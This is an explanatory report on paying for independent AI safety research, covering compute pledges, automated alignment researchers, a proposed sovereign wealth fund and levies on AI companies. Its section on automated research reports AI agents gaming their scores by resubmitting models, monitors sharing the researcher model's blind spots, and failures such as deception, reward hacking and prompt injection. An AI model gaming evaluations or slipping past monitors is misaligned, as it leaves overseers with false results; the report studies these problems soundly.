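Some researchers would prefer to take no money from the companies they study. The sums in the two shared funds only weakly support the usual objection that the field would then shrink because few others will pay. OpenAI's $7.5 million and the whole AI Safety Fund, including its charitable donors' share, total about $17.5 million, less than half of Redwood's grant. A group that wants to audit developers can afford to refuse their corporate gifts if it has a backer like Coefficient.

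The objection is much stronger for personal wealth. Refusing money from anyone who owns AI shares would exclude Anthropic's founders and employees, and arguably Moskovitz. Governments could replace some of that money, and the Alignment Project shows that a public body can hand out research money competently. But governments would have to start soon and pay enough to keep good staff, which Berger says they have struggled to do.

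Researchers could accept some AI money but refuse any from the company they are examining or its main owners, and limit how much of their budget comes from any other developer and those connected to it. Under this rule, Redwood could have used Coefficient's grant to investigate OpenAI, but would have needed another funder to investigate Anthropic. Few large private funders of AI safety are unconnected to Anthropic, and the richest of these, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

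## Can the surplus be set aside as computing power and AI labour?

Safety researchers cannot buy some of the things they need, such as access to an unreleased model, and a small nonprofit buying chips has to compete with companies that sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. *Future of compute review*, a submission to a British government review, says that academic researchers have far less computing power than industry researchers, and argues that narrowing the gap would improve scrutiny of commercial research.

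A developer can contribute computing time and access to its models. But it can see what the researchers run and can cut them off, whereas a group with cash can switch to another provider.

### What a share of the computing budget is worth

Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion within twelve months. Assuming 80 percent of that is for computing, the year's computing budget is $56 billion. One percent of that budget would be $560 million, enough for about 15 grants the size of Redwood Research's.

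Anthropic already uses more than that on its own safety work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety took about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. If we also assume that research and development takes half of the $56 billion, 6 percent of it comes to about $1.7 billion a year. That exceeds the $1 billion in grants for all purposes that the OpenAI Foundation had approved by December 2026. However, Anthropic's own staff decide how to use this computing power, so the safety research it supports is not independent.

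### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-known promise of this kind dates from 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it worded the promise slightly differently, as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

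The 20 percent therefore applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If "secured" meant the roughly 200 megawatts already running in 2023, 20 percent was about 40 megawatts, or about 2 percent of what the company had two years later. The amount would have been larger if OpenAI was also counting chips it had ordered but not received.

The team apparently got much less than the promised 20 percent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said its total computing budget never came close to that level. The company reviewed budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or almost nothing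 until the last year.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI could point out that it had promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to one team, and that it expected "many teams" to contribute. More than three of the four years also remained when the team closed. This makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but a promise with such loose terms is little help to researchers who need chips in a given quarter.

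### A promise that outsiders could check

| Term | OpenAI's promise in 2023 | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Compute", with no definition | Hours on a standard chip, with published conversion rates |
| Baseline | What OpenAI had secured by July 2023, with no figure | A share of current capacity, or a stated number of chip-hours |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly minimum | A minimum for every quarter |
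| Priority in a shortage | None | Cuts to safety work no deeper than cuts to other research |
| What counts | Alignment of superintelligence, by any team | A published definition, with samples of real projects |
| Auditor | None | An outsider who can inspect the records and publish the totals |

The rule for shortages probably matters most, because a developer is most tempted to take chips from safety work when it is short of them.

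Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the accounting could work. A company would log every computing job with the chip type, the hours and the person responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sort the jobs by purpose. Every two weeks it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

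Dean and Larsen designed their method to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A safety pledge would need its own rule for such work. They concede that the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, though they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the method with those measures could check a pledge of 25 percent but not one of 5 percent.

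An auditor also needs permission to publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A contract for a computing pledge should at least guarantee that the auditor can publish the totals.

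A share fixed years ahead could turn out to be wrong. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing before anyone knows how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the research also makes models more capable. Early safety work can also help a lot in the model. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers it to 51 percent. These figures depend on the assumed effectiveness of safety research, which nobody has measured well, so the finding about fixed shares is more useful than the probabilities.

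### Has any laboratory made a newer promise?

No developer appears to have made a comparable numerical promise since 2023. Anthropic published its division of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it would let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Publishing them does not oblige Anthropic to keep the share at 6 percent. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on people, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

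OpenAI has a newer, separate figure of about 20 percent for the extra computing power used by its new monitoring of its own models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a large and worthwhile use of computing power. But if a pledge did not define safety work, a company could meet it entirely with monitoring that it needed anyway, and fund no new research.

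AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they conduct openly. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, so the proposal is mainly a way to slow AI development.

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) makes a milder proposal, in which companies promise the 25 percent now but deliver it only when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. The strongest public model in the post's comparison scores 169. Like the Windfall Clause, this promise is easy to make because it takes effect later. Its trigger is better for safety, though, because it depends on how capable models are rather than on profits. The case for 25 percent is weaker,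 since it rests on a comparison with the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation's right to free help

The OpenAI Foundation already has a legal claim to contributions in kind. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed, OpenAI must provide, free of charge, the services and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. These include AI models, advanced research, intellectual property, technical tools and the company's employees. If the two sides cannot agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

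This is much stronger than the 2023 promise, because someone outside the company can insist on it. A foundation that wanted to test an unreleased model would not have to persuade OpenAI to sell it access.

The Foundation's right is limited by the word "reasonably" and by who decides what is reasonable. The memorandum sets no amount and does not mention raw computing power, although its list is open-ended. It also allows OpenAI to protect the value of its intellectual property. The right belongs to the Foundation, so a university or nonprofit with a grant from it could not demand anything from OpenAI directly. In a chip shortage, the company could call a large request unreasonable, and most of the directors settling the dispute would also sit on the company's board. A standing allowance, agreed in advance, would make such disputes less likely.

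### Can computing power do the research itself?

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. If this worked, donating computing power would also provide research labour. Researchers already use AI for such labour on a small scale. Gan, for example, had Claude derive and check the model's algebra and write the simulation code.

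The best evidence so far is an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, one type of misbehaviour to reduce in a small open model. The ten types were:

- agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy)
- complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
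- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- exploiting loopholes in a goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

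The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.9 after it, the method has closed 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75 percent. For each failure, the study combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one test scored zero overall.

The leading methods improved behaviour on all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, after up to eight hours' work each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

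The comparison favoured the agents, which could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw it tested. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that one researcher closed about two-thirds of the gap in one try.

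The evidence for a difference in cost is stronger. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the training runs, while one researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200.

In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both figures cover only the ten failures. Outsiders can repeat the small-model experiments because Anthropic has published the software, but only Anthropic could supply an unfinished Opus 4.8. The experiment closest to real development therefore depended on access that a cash grant could not have bought.

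A smaller study from a few months earlier gives reason for caution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training costs. They far outperformed two human researchers on small models, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

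At $22 an hour, the $560 million in the earlier example would buy about 25 million hours of such work. The field probably doesn't have enough well-measured problems to fill those hours. For now, people must be paid to do much of the work of deciding what to measure, building tests that agents can't game and judging whether the results mean anything. A fund given a large amount of machine time would therefore need more cash too.

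### When AI checks AI

Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from confirmed cheating. But the same model did the research and the monitoring, so the monitor may have missed kinds of cheating that the model is bad at recognising. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

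Honest agents could also mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that answers to the most important questions in alignment can't be reliably scored. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers overlook.

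Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three checks each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. If they share a blind spot, the chance can be as high as 20 percent, which is 25 times what a developer that assumed independence would expect.

Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute offer an argument rather than a measurement, and human researchers share blind spots too. The August study does not refute them, because it covered only failures that existing tests can measure. The study acknowledges this limit, and its title, originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, now omits "Reliably" and includes "Well-characterized". A safety fund could reduce the danger by having another developer's model check the work and paying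 people to examine a random sample closely, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

### Money owed to AI systems

AI agents cannot own property, so whatever they earn belongs to the companies or customers that run them. A few writers have still proposed paying AI systems, mainly to protect humans. Lukas Finnveden's 2025 essay *Being honest with AIs* considers rewarding systems that admit their goals differ from their developers' goals. The rewards would cost much less than the damage from discovering the difference too late. A system has little reason to believe such an offer, because developers often deceive models in tests and the system could not sue for payment. An outside trustee could make the promise more credible by holding the money and spending it as the system had asked, if some person or organisation could sue the trustee for failing to do so. It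 would still be hard to decide which copy or version of a model had earned the reward, and the trustee would need the right to refuse dangerous requests.

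## Would a government-owned fund pay for safety or only for dividends?

A government can take part of AI companies' value by law, without relying on gifts or company promises. It could hold shares in those companies through a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund it owns on behalf of the public. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the largest such plan on 18 June 2026. His office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, about 25 times the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, but the bill reserves none of it for safety research.

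### What the Sanders bill would take

The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from the following activities:

- running large data centres suited to AI
- making chips and other hardware for AI
- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations
- researching or making advanced robots

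The tax would reach far beyond the companies that build models. If a half stake in the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. Even at their November valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would account for less than a fifth of that. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part.

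A company would pay the tax once, in new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

The government would also get a matching share for every share the company issued later, including shares given to employees. This would make raising money much more expensive. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to investors and its value rises by the same amount. The government gets half of that increase without paying for it, so the existing private owners lose $5 billion. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, this rule would have cost its existing private owners about $61 billion.

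The tax would also shrink the private wealth that might otherwise pay for safety research. If investors valued the companies as before, the tax would halve the OpenAI Foundation's stake to about $137 billion and the Anthropic founders' pledge to about $60 billion.

### Would everyone get $1,000?

The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less administrative costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. That matches the figure of "more than $1,000" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

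The harder problem is finding the cash. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A fund that owns half of each company receives half of its dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. In 2024, the companies in the S&P 500 index, which includes most of America's largest, together paid about $630 billion in dividends.

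The early payments would therefore probably be far below $1,000, unless the fund sold shares. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell shares, but the text only prevents payments from forcing a sale. The $7 trillion estimate also uses June 2026 valuations, and investors would probably pay less for companies in which the government held half the votes.

### What the bill reserves for safety

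Congress could spend the annual 5 percent on direct payments and on a decent standard of living, which the bill defines as including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. Safety research and AI oversight are not on the list. Spending one percent of the planned payout on them would provide $3.5 billion a year and cost each American about $10.

The closest thing to an oversight budget is the money for running the fund. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, which would pay the commission's costs without a fixed limit. The commission could presumably hire people to examine AI models before it decided how to vote its shares, but the bill caps staff pay at a federal rate of roughly $185,000 a year, well below what AI companies pay experienced researchers. Grants to outside laboratories would be hard to justify as a running cost.

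The president would appoint the seven commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's approval. One would need experience of AI, and another would represent public safety or national security. Commissioners could not own shares in covered companies, or work for one in the five years after leaving. Four would come from candidates listed by the Senate majority leader and three from candidates listed by the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office describes these lists as bipartisan, but one party often holds both posts. The main protection for the other party is a limit of four commissioners from any one party.

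Sanders has put most of his safety policy in a separate bill. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence, pausing advanced AI development until new rules are in place, and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before developers could deploy them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

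The bill to create the fund, S. 4825, has not advanced either. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later action. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

### Voting shares as a means of oversight

Supporters of the bill care about control as well as money. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the scholars who proposed it, argues that the tax would make the public "owners with a voice" inside the largest AI companies.

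Half of the votes can block a shareholder resolution but not pass one, and shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model. The commission would therefore work mainly through the boards, where it would have to place as many representatives as its shares allowed. Those directors could ask for test results and incident reports that outsiders seldom see. They could also propose that no powerful model be released without the board's consent. With exactly half the seats, they would need one more vote to adopt this rule, but once it existed they could block a release by themselves.

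Under the bill, other shareholders could not sue these directors for putting public safety ahead of profit. But public safety is one of the commission's five goals, along with worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so one director could cite solvency to support a release that another opposed on safety grounds.

The bill could also disrupt existing oversight. It would give the government half of every class of shares. Read literally, this includes the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares and the Class T share of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The commission would then share both bodies' power to choose directors. The Foundation's safety committee would probably keep its contractual right to halt releases, but the Foundation would need the commission's help to replace directors who ignored the committee.

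Another clause would stop the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. This sensibly protects against a government-run cartel, but depending on how courts read the clause, it might also rule out the greatest safety benefit of common ownership. Without the clause, an owner of half of every developer could ask them all to delay dangerous models together, so that none lost customers to a rival.

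A golden share, which carries special governance rights such as a veto over major decisions, could give the government control without a financial stake. The American government received one as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over dangerous releases and no claim on profits. It would not raise money for research, but the government would have no financial reason to rush a release.

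### OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House

The companies have proposed ways to share AI wealth that would leave them with much more of it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens, but the paper left open how to finance it, according to The Decoder. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

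OpenAI's more specific proposal, that each AI company give the government a 5 percent stake, emerged in July, when talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At the November valuation, OpenAI's own 5 percent would be worth about $62.5 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that a year would provide $3.1 billion, or about $9 per American. That amount is trivial as a public dividend, so a stake this small suits safety research much better than the purpose OpenAI has in mind.

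Anthropic's ideas are less definite. The Sanders bill lists the company among the industry's supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, but Anthropic's October 2025 paper presented such a fund only as one option for a severe economic disruption. Axios reports that Anthropic has since argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments early, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. Roll Call reported that Amodei also suggested in a June essay that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. All these ideas aim to support incomes. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

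President Trump likes the general idea of public stakes in AI companies. He told reporters in June that they could become "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), which also reports that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent. When *Time* later asked whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might."

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to buy them, costing around $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. In the largest chip deal, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of Intel and did not get a board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government a reason to want higher profits but little power over safety. The administration may also need new legislation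 to buy one, because it acquired the Intel shares under a semiconductor subsidy law that does not cover AI developers.

### Objections to government ownership

The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, warned in August that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. It did not give the grounds, but the most obvious is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. Defenders of the bill can reply that it imposes an excise tax on AI activity, and that Congress has wide powers to tax. They might win, but a tax that takes half of a company's shares instead of cash would severely test those powers. Buying the shares or accepting a voluntary gift such as OpenAI's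 would avoid this problem.

Senator Angus King of Maine objects in principle to government ownership. He told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that it creates a "built-in conflict of interest" when the government considers a regulation that might reduce a company's profits. The OpenAI Foundation already has this conflict, and a government that owned half of OpenAI would have more than twice as much at stake as the Foundation has now. The conflict looked worse because OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation.

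A yearly cheque that rises and falls with AI shares would give millions of voters a visible reason to oppose delays to AI. The best counterargument is that the government already has an interest in every company's success, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, and it still regulates companies. But that tax goes into a general budget, where nobody notices what one company contributed. The conflict of interest would be smaller if the fund paid for general services or safety work instead of sending money to individuals.

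Government contracts raise a related problem. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia told Chalfant that other bidders may expect officials to favour a company in which the government owns shares. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared that the government would commit to one or two companies and then find a better one. Taking the same percentage stake in every developer would largely address both concerns. The Sanders bill does this for companies above its threshold, although smaller rivals could still suspect favouritism. OpenAI's plan would do it only if other developers agreed to join.

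A fund made up entirely of AI shares would also lose heavily if the market fell. The Congressional Research Service compares the present boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, which ended in sharp losses. The government's Intel stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a selloff cut it to about $41 billion. If the Sanders fund fell by the same proportion, the payment would drop from about $1,030 to $690. The senator's office replies that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still lose money. A better defence is that AI shares should be worth most if AI replaces many workers, which is when the public would most need the income. This defence does not apply to paying safety researchers, who need a steady income.

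Finally, the bill would pay only people in the United States, although its justification is that AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence". By that reasoning, a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Chicago. The practical reply is that Congress can tax American companies and answers to American voters, and no legislature can do the same for the whole world. But the benefits of safety spending are the easiest part of a national fund to share with people abroad, because a published method for making AI systems safer would be useful in any country.

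### What Norway and Alaska do differently

Supporters of the bill often point to two public funds built from oil revenue. Norway's is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, with about $2 trillion. Alaska's has over $80 billion and pays residents a yearly dividend.

| | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Alaska Permanent Fund | Sanders's proposed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The state's oil and gas income | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | New shares that AI companies must issue |
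| Spending rule | About 3 percent a year, the expected return after inflation | 5 percent of a five-year average value | Up to 5 percent of the same year's average value |
| Political control | Parliament sets the limits and the central bank invests | Trustees chosen by the governor invest and the legislature decides spending | Seven commissioners manage the shares and Congress decides spending |
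| Ethical exclusions | Tobacco, some weapons, much of the coal industry, companies involved in serious abuses | No comparable list | None |

Both oil funds turn income from a state-controlled resource into a broad mix of investments. Norway's fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares. The Sanders fund would own half of each company in one industry, and its spending would be less steady. If the fund's value halved, its payout would halve too once the fall had lasted a full year. Basing the payout on the fund's average value over five years would limit the first year's cut to about 10 percent.

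Alaska's fund shows that earmarks can be cut. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which depends on an ordinary statute. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. The dividend now competes with public services for money in every budget, and according to the Sanders bill, it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Legislators could cut a safety programme much more easily than a cheque that goes to nearly every voter.

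An independent council recommends which companies Norway's fund should exclude on ethical grounds, and the central bank's board decides. In November 2025, parliament suspended new exclusions while the government had the rules reviewed. Ministers had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which are among its biggest holdings. This is close to the conflict that King described, and it arose in one of the best-run public funds in the world. A fund that existed to own AI shares would find it even harder to drop an unsafe developer.

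The Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards that sovereign wealth funds agreed to in 2008, address some of these risks. Under them, a fund should have operationally independent managers, invest on economic and financial grounds, publicly disclose any other aims, and vote its shares in ways that protect their financial value. The Sanders bill meets the disclosure standard well because it sets out the commission's goals and requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter. It deliberately departs from the voting standard by allowing directors to sacrifice profit for public safety. A fund meant to supervise AI companies would have to do the same. The principles were written to reassure countries that foreign governments would invest like ordinary shareholders, so they are a poor guide to using shares for oversight.

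### What happened to the tobacco money

The 1998 tobacco settlement shows what legislatures may do with a large new source of money that isn't firmly earmarked. The four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. The states had sued over the cost of treating smokers. The agreement let each state spend its payments as it liked, though many people had expected much of the money to go toward preventing smoking.

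The U.S. Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 the states allocated 3.5 percent of their tobacco settlement money to tobacco control, about 30 percent to health care, and 23 percent to filling holes in state budgets. Some states sold their rights to future payments for cash up front. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that in the 2024 budget year states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and spend $729 million, or 2.8 percent, on preventing smoking and helping people quit, less than a quarter of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended.

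The settlement also gave the states an interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond.

The agreement did reserve some money for prevention, providing about $1.45 billion by 2003 for a public education campaign run by a new national foundation, now called Truth Initiative. In a 2005 study, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the foundation's advertisements. The estimate comes from survey data rather than an experiment, but it suggests that the earmarked money did some good. But the education payments would continue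 after 2003 only if the companies that had signed the agreement kept at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market. The payments stopped because those companies lost customers to cheaper brands and their share fell below that level.

Even 2.8 percent of the Sanders fund's planned payout would be $9.8 billion a year, far more than safety research could quickly absorb. The states at least received their tobacco money because of the harm smoking does, but the Sanders bill does not list safety research among its permitted uses, so safety research could easily get nothing. An amendment could give a named body a fixed percentage before Congress divides the rest. Those payments should not depend on any company's market share, because the need for safety research will not shrink when a new developer overtakes the old ones.

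## Can levies and fees pay for oversight without an endowment?

A legislature can give oversight a steady income without owning shares in AI companies by charging the companies every year and spending the money as it arrives. A levy is a compulsory charge on an activity, such as selling AI or running a data centre, while a fee pays for something specific, such as a licence or an inspection. The legislature has to choose what to charge for and stop the companies that pay from gaining power over the people who check them.

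### Five possible charges

| Charge on | Who pays | What the collector measures | Easiest ways to avoid it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The developer | Sales in audited accounts | Bundling AI with other products | With the first sales |
| Tokens | The company running the model | Its usage logs | Running open models privately, or counting tokens differently | With the first use |
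| Computing | The owner or renter of the chips | Logs of chip-hours | Training abroad | When training begins |
| Electricity | The data centre's operator | Electricity meters | Building the next site abroad | When the site switches on |
| Licence or audit | The developer | Licences held, or the regulator's costs | Staying below the size threshold | When the law requires registration |

All five would bring in money before AI companies make profits. The charges on computing and electricity would start even before a model had customers.

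Revenue is the easiest basis for a levy to verify because accountants and tax authorities already check it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so they could hardly disguise their AI sales as something else. But Google can add AI to its search engine or office software without charging separately for it, and then dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI.

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, each usually a word or part of one. Each developer decides how its models divide text, so the same page can contain more tokens for one model than for another. Falling prices are a bigger problem for a per-token fee. *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) puts the fall at roughly tenfold a year for a given level of ability. At that rate, a fee of 10 cents per million tokens would be 1 percent of a $10 price this year and 100 percent of the price two years later. If legislators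 lowered the fee along with the price, revenue would shrink too, unless usage grew as fast as prices fell.

A charge on computing is the levy most closely tied to danger, since the most capable models generally need the largest training runs. But it depends on logs that the companies keep themselves, and outside auditors would need to check them.

### The token tax and the electricity charge

In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would give the government 3 percent of the revenue from language models to redistribute, The Decoder reported. Because the tax is on revenue, a company that gave its tokens away would owe nothing. Amodei said the tax was obviously not in his economic interest. In the third quarter of 2026 it would have cost Anthropic about $510 million, nearly doubling its loss. He proposed it to help people who lose their jobs, so it would fund oversight only if legislators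 reserved part of the money for that purpose.

Jason Valenti, the product manager who wrote that the Windfall Clause had gone unused, prefers a levy on electricity use. His proposal has two layers, and the second is a version of that clause. The first would start at once and charge AI data centres above 25 megawatts around $2 for each megawatt-hour they use. Whoever holds the site's electricity account would pay the levy and pass the cost on to tenants. The proposal counts affiliated sites together so that operators can't avoid the charge by splitting a large site into small ones.

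Valenti uses the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, as an example. At full size it would use 9 to 10 million megawatt-hours a year and pay a charge of $18 million to $20 million, about 4 percent of its electricity bill. The charge is hard to escape because the electricity is used in Abilene even if the tenants or their plans change, as they have repeatedly since construction began. But a utility's meter can miss power a site generates itself, and xAI's campus in Memphis has run partly on its own gas turbines. The law would have to require meters on those as well.

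Valenti expects a charge of $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour to raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by the end of the decade, though he says in a forum post that he is unsure he has set the numbers right. All the money would go into a permanent fund that pays equal dividends to citizens. He argues that politicians quietly redirect money reserved for abstract purposes, while voters defend payments they receive themselves. The tobacco settlement supports his point about politicians. But his own figures show that the charge would suit oversight better, because it would be too small to pay a noticeable dividend for at least a decade, while revenue from five campuses the size of Abilene could support a national AI safety institute.

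### What half a percent would raise

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. A 0.5 percent charge on that revenue would raise $540 million a year, of which Anthropic would pay $340 million and OpenAI $200 million. The estimate leaves out Google and Meta, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from their advertising revenue.

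Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded public body of its kind, had a budget of about £66 million (roughly $90 million) in the 2025–26 financial year. The charge would pay for six such institutes, and a rate of less than 0.1 percent would pay for one. Amodei's 3 percent would raise $3.2 billion.

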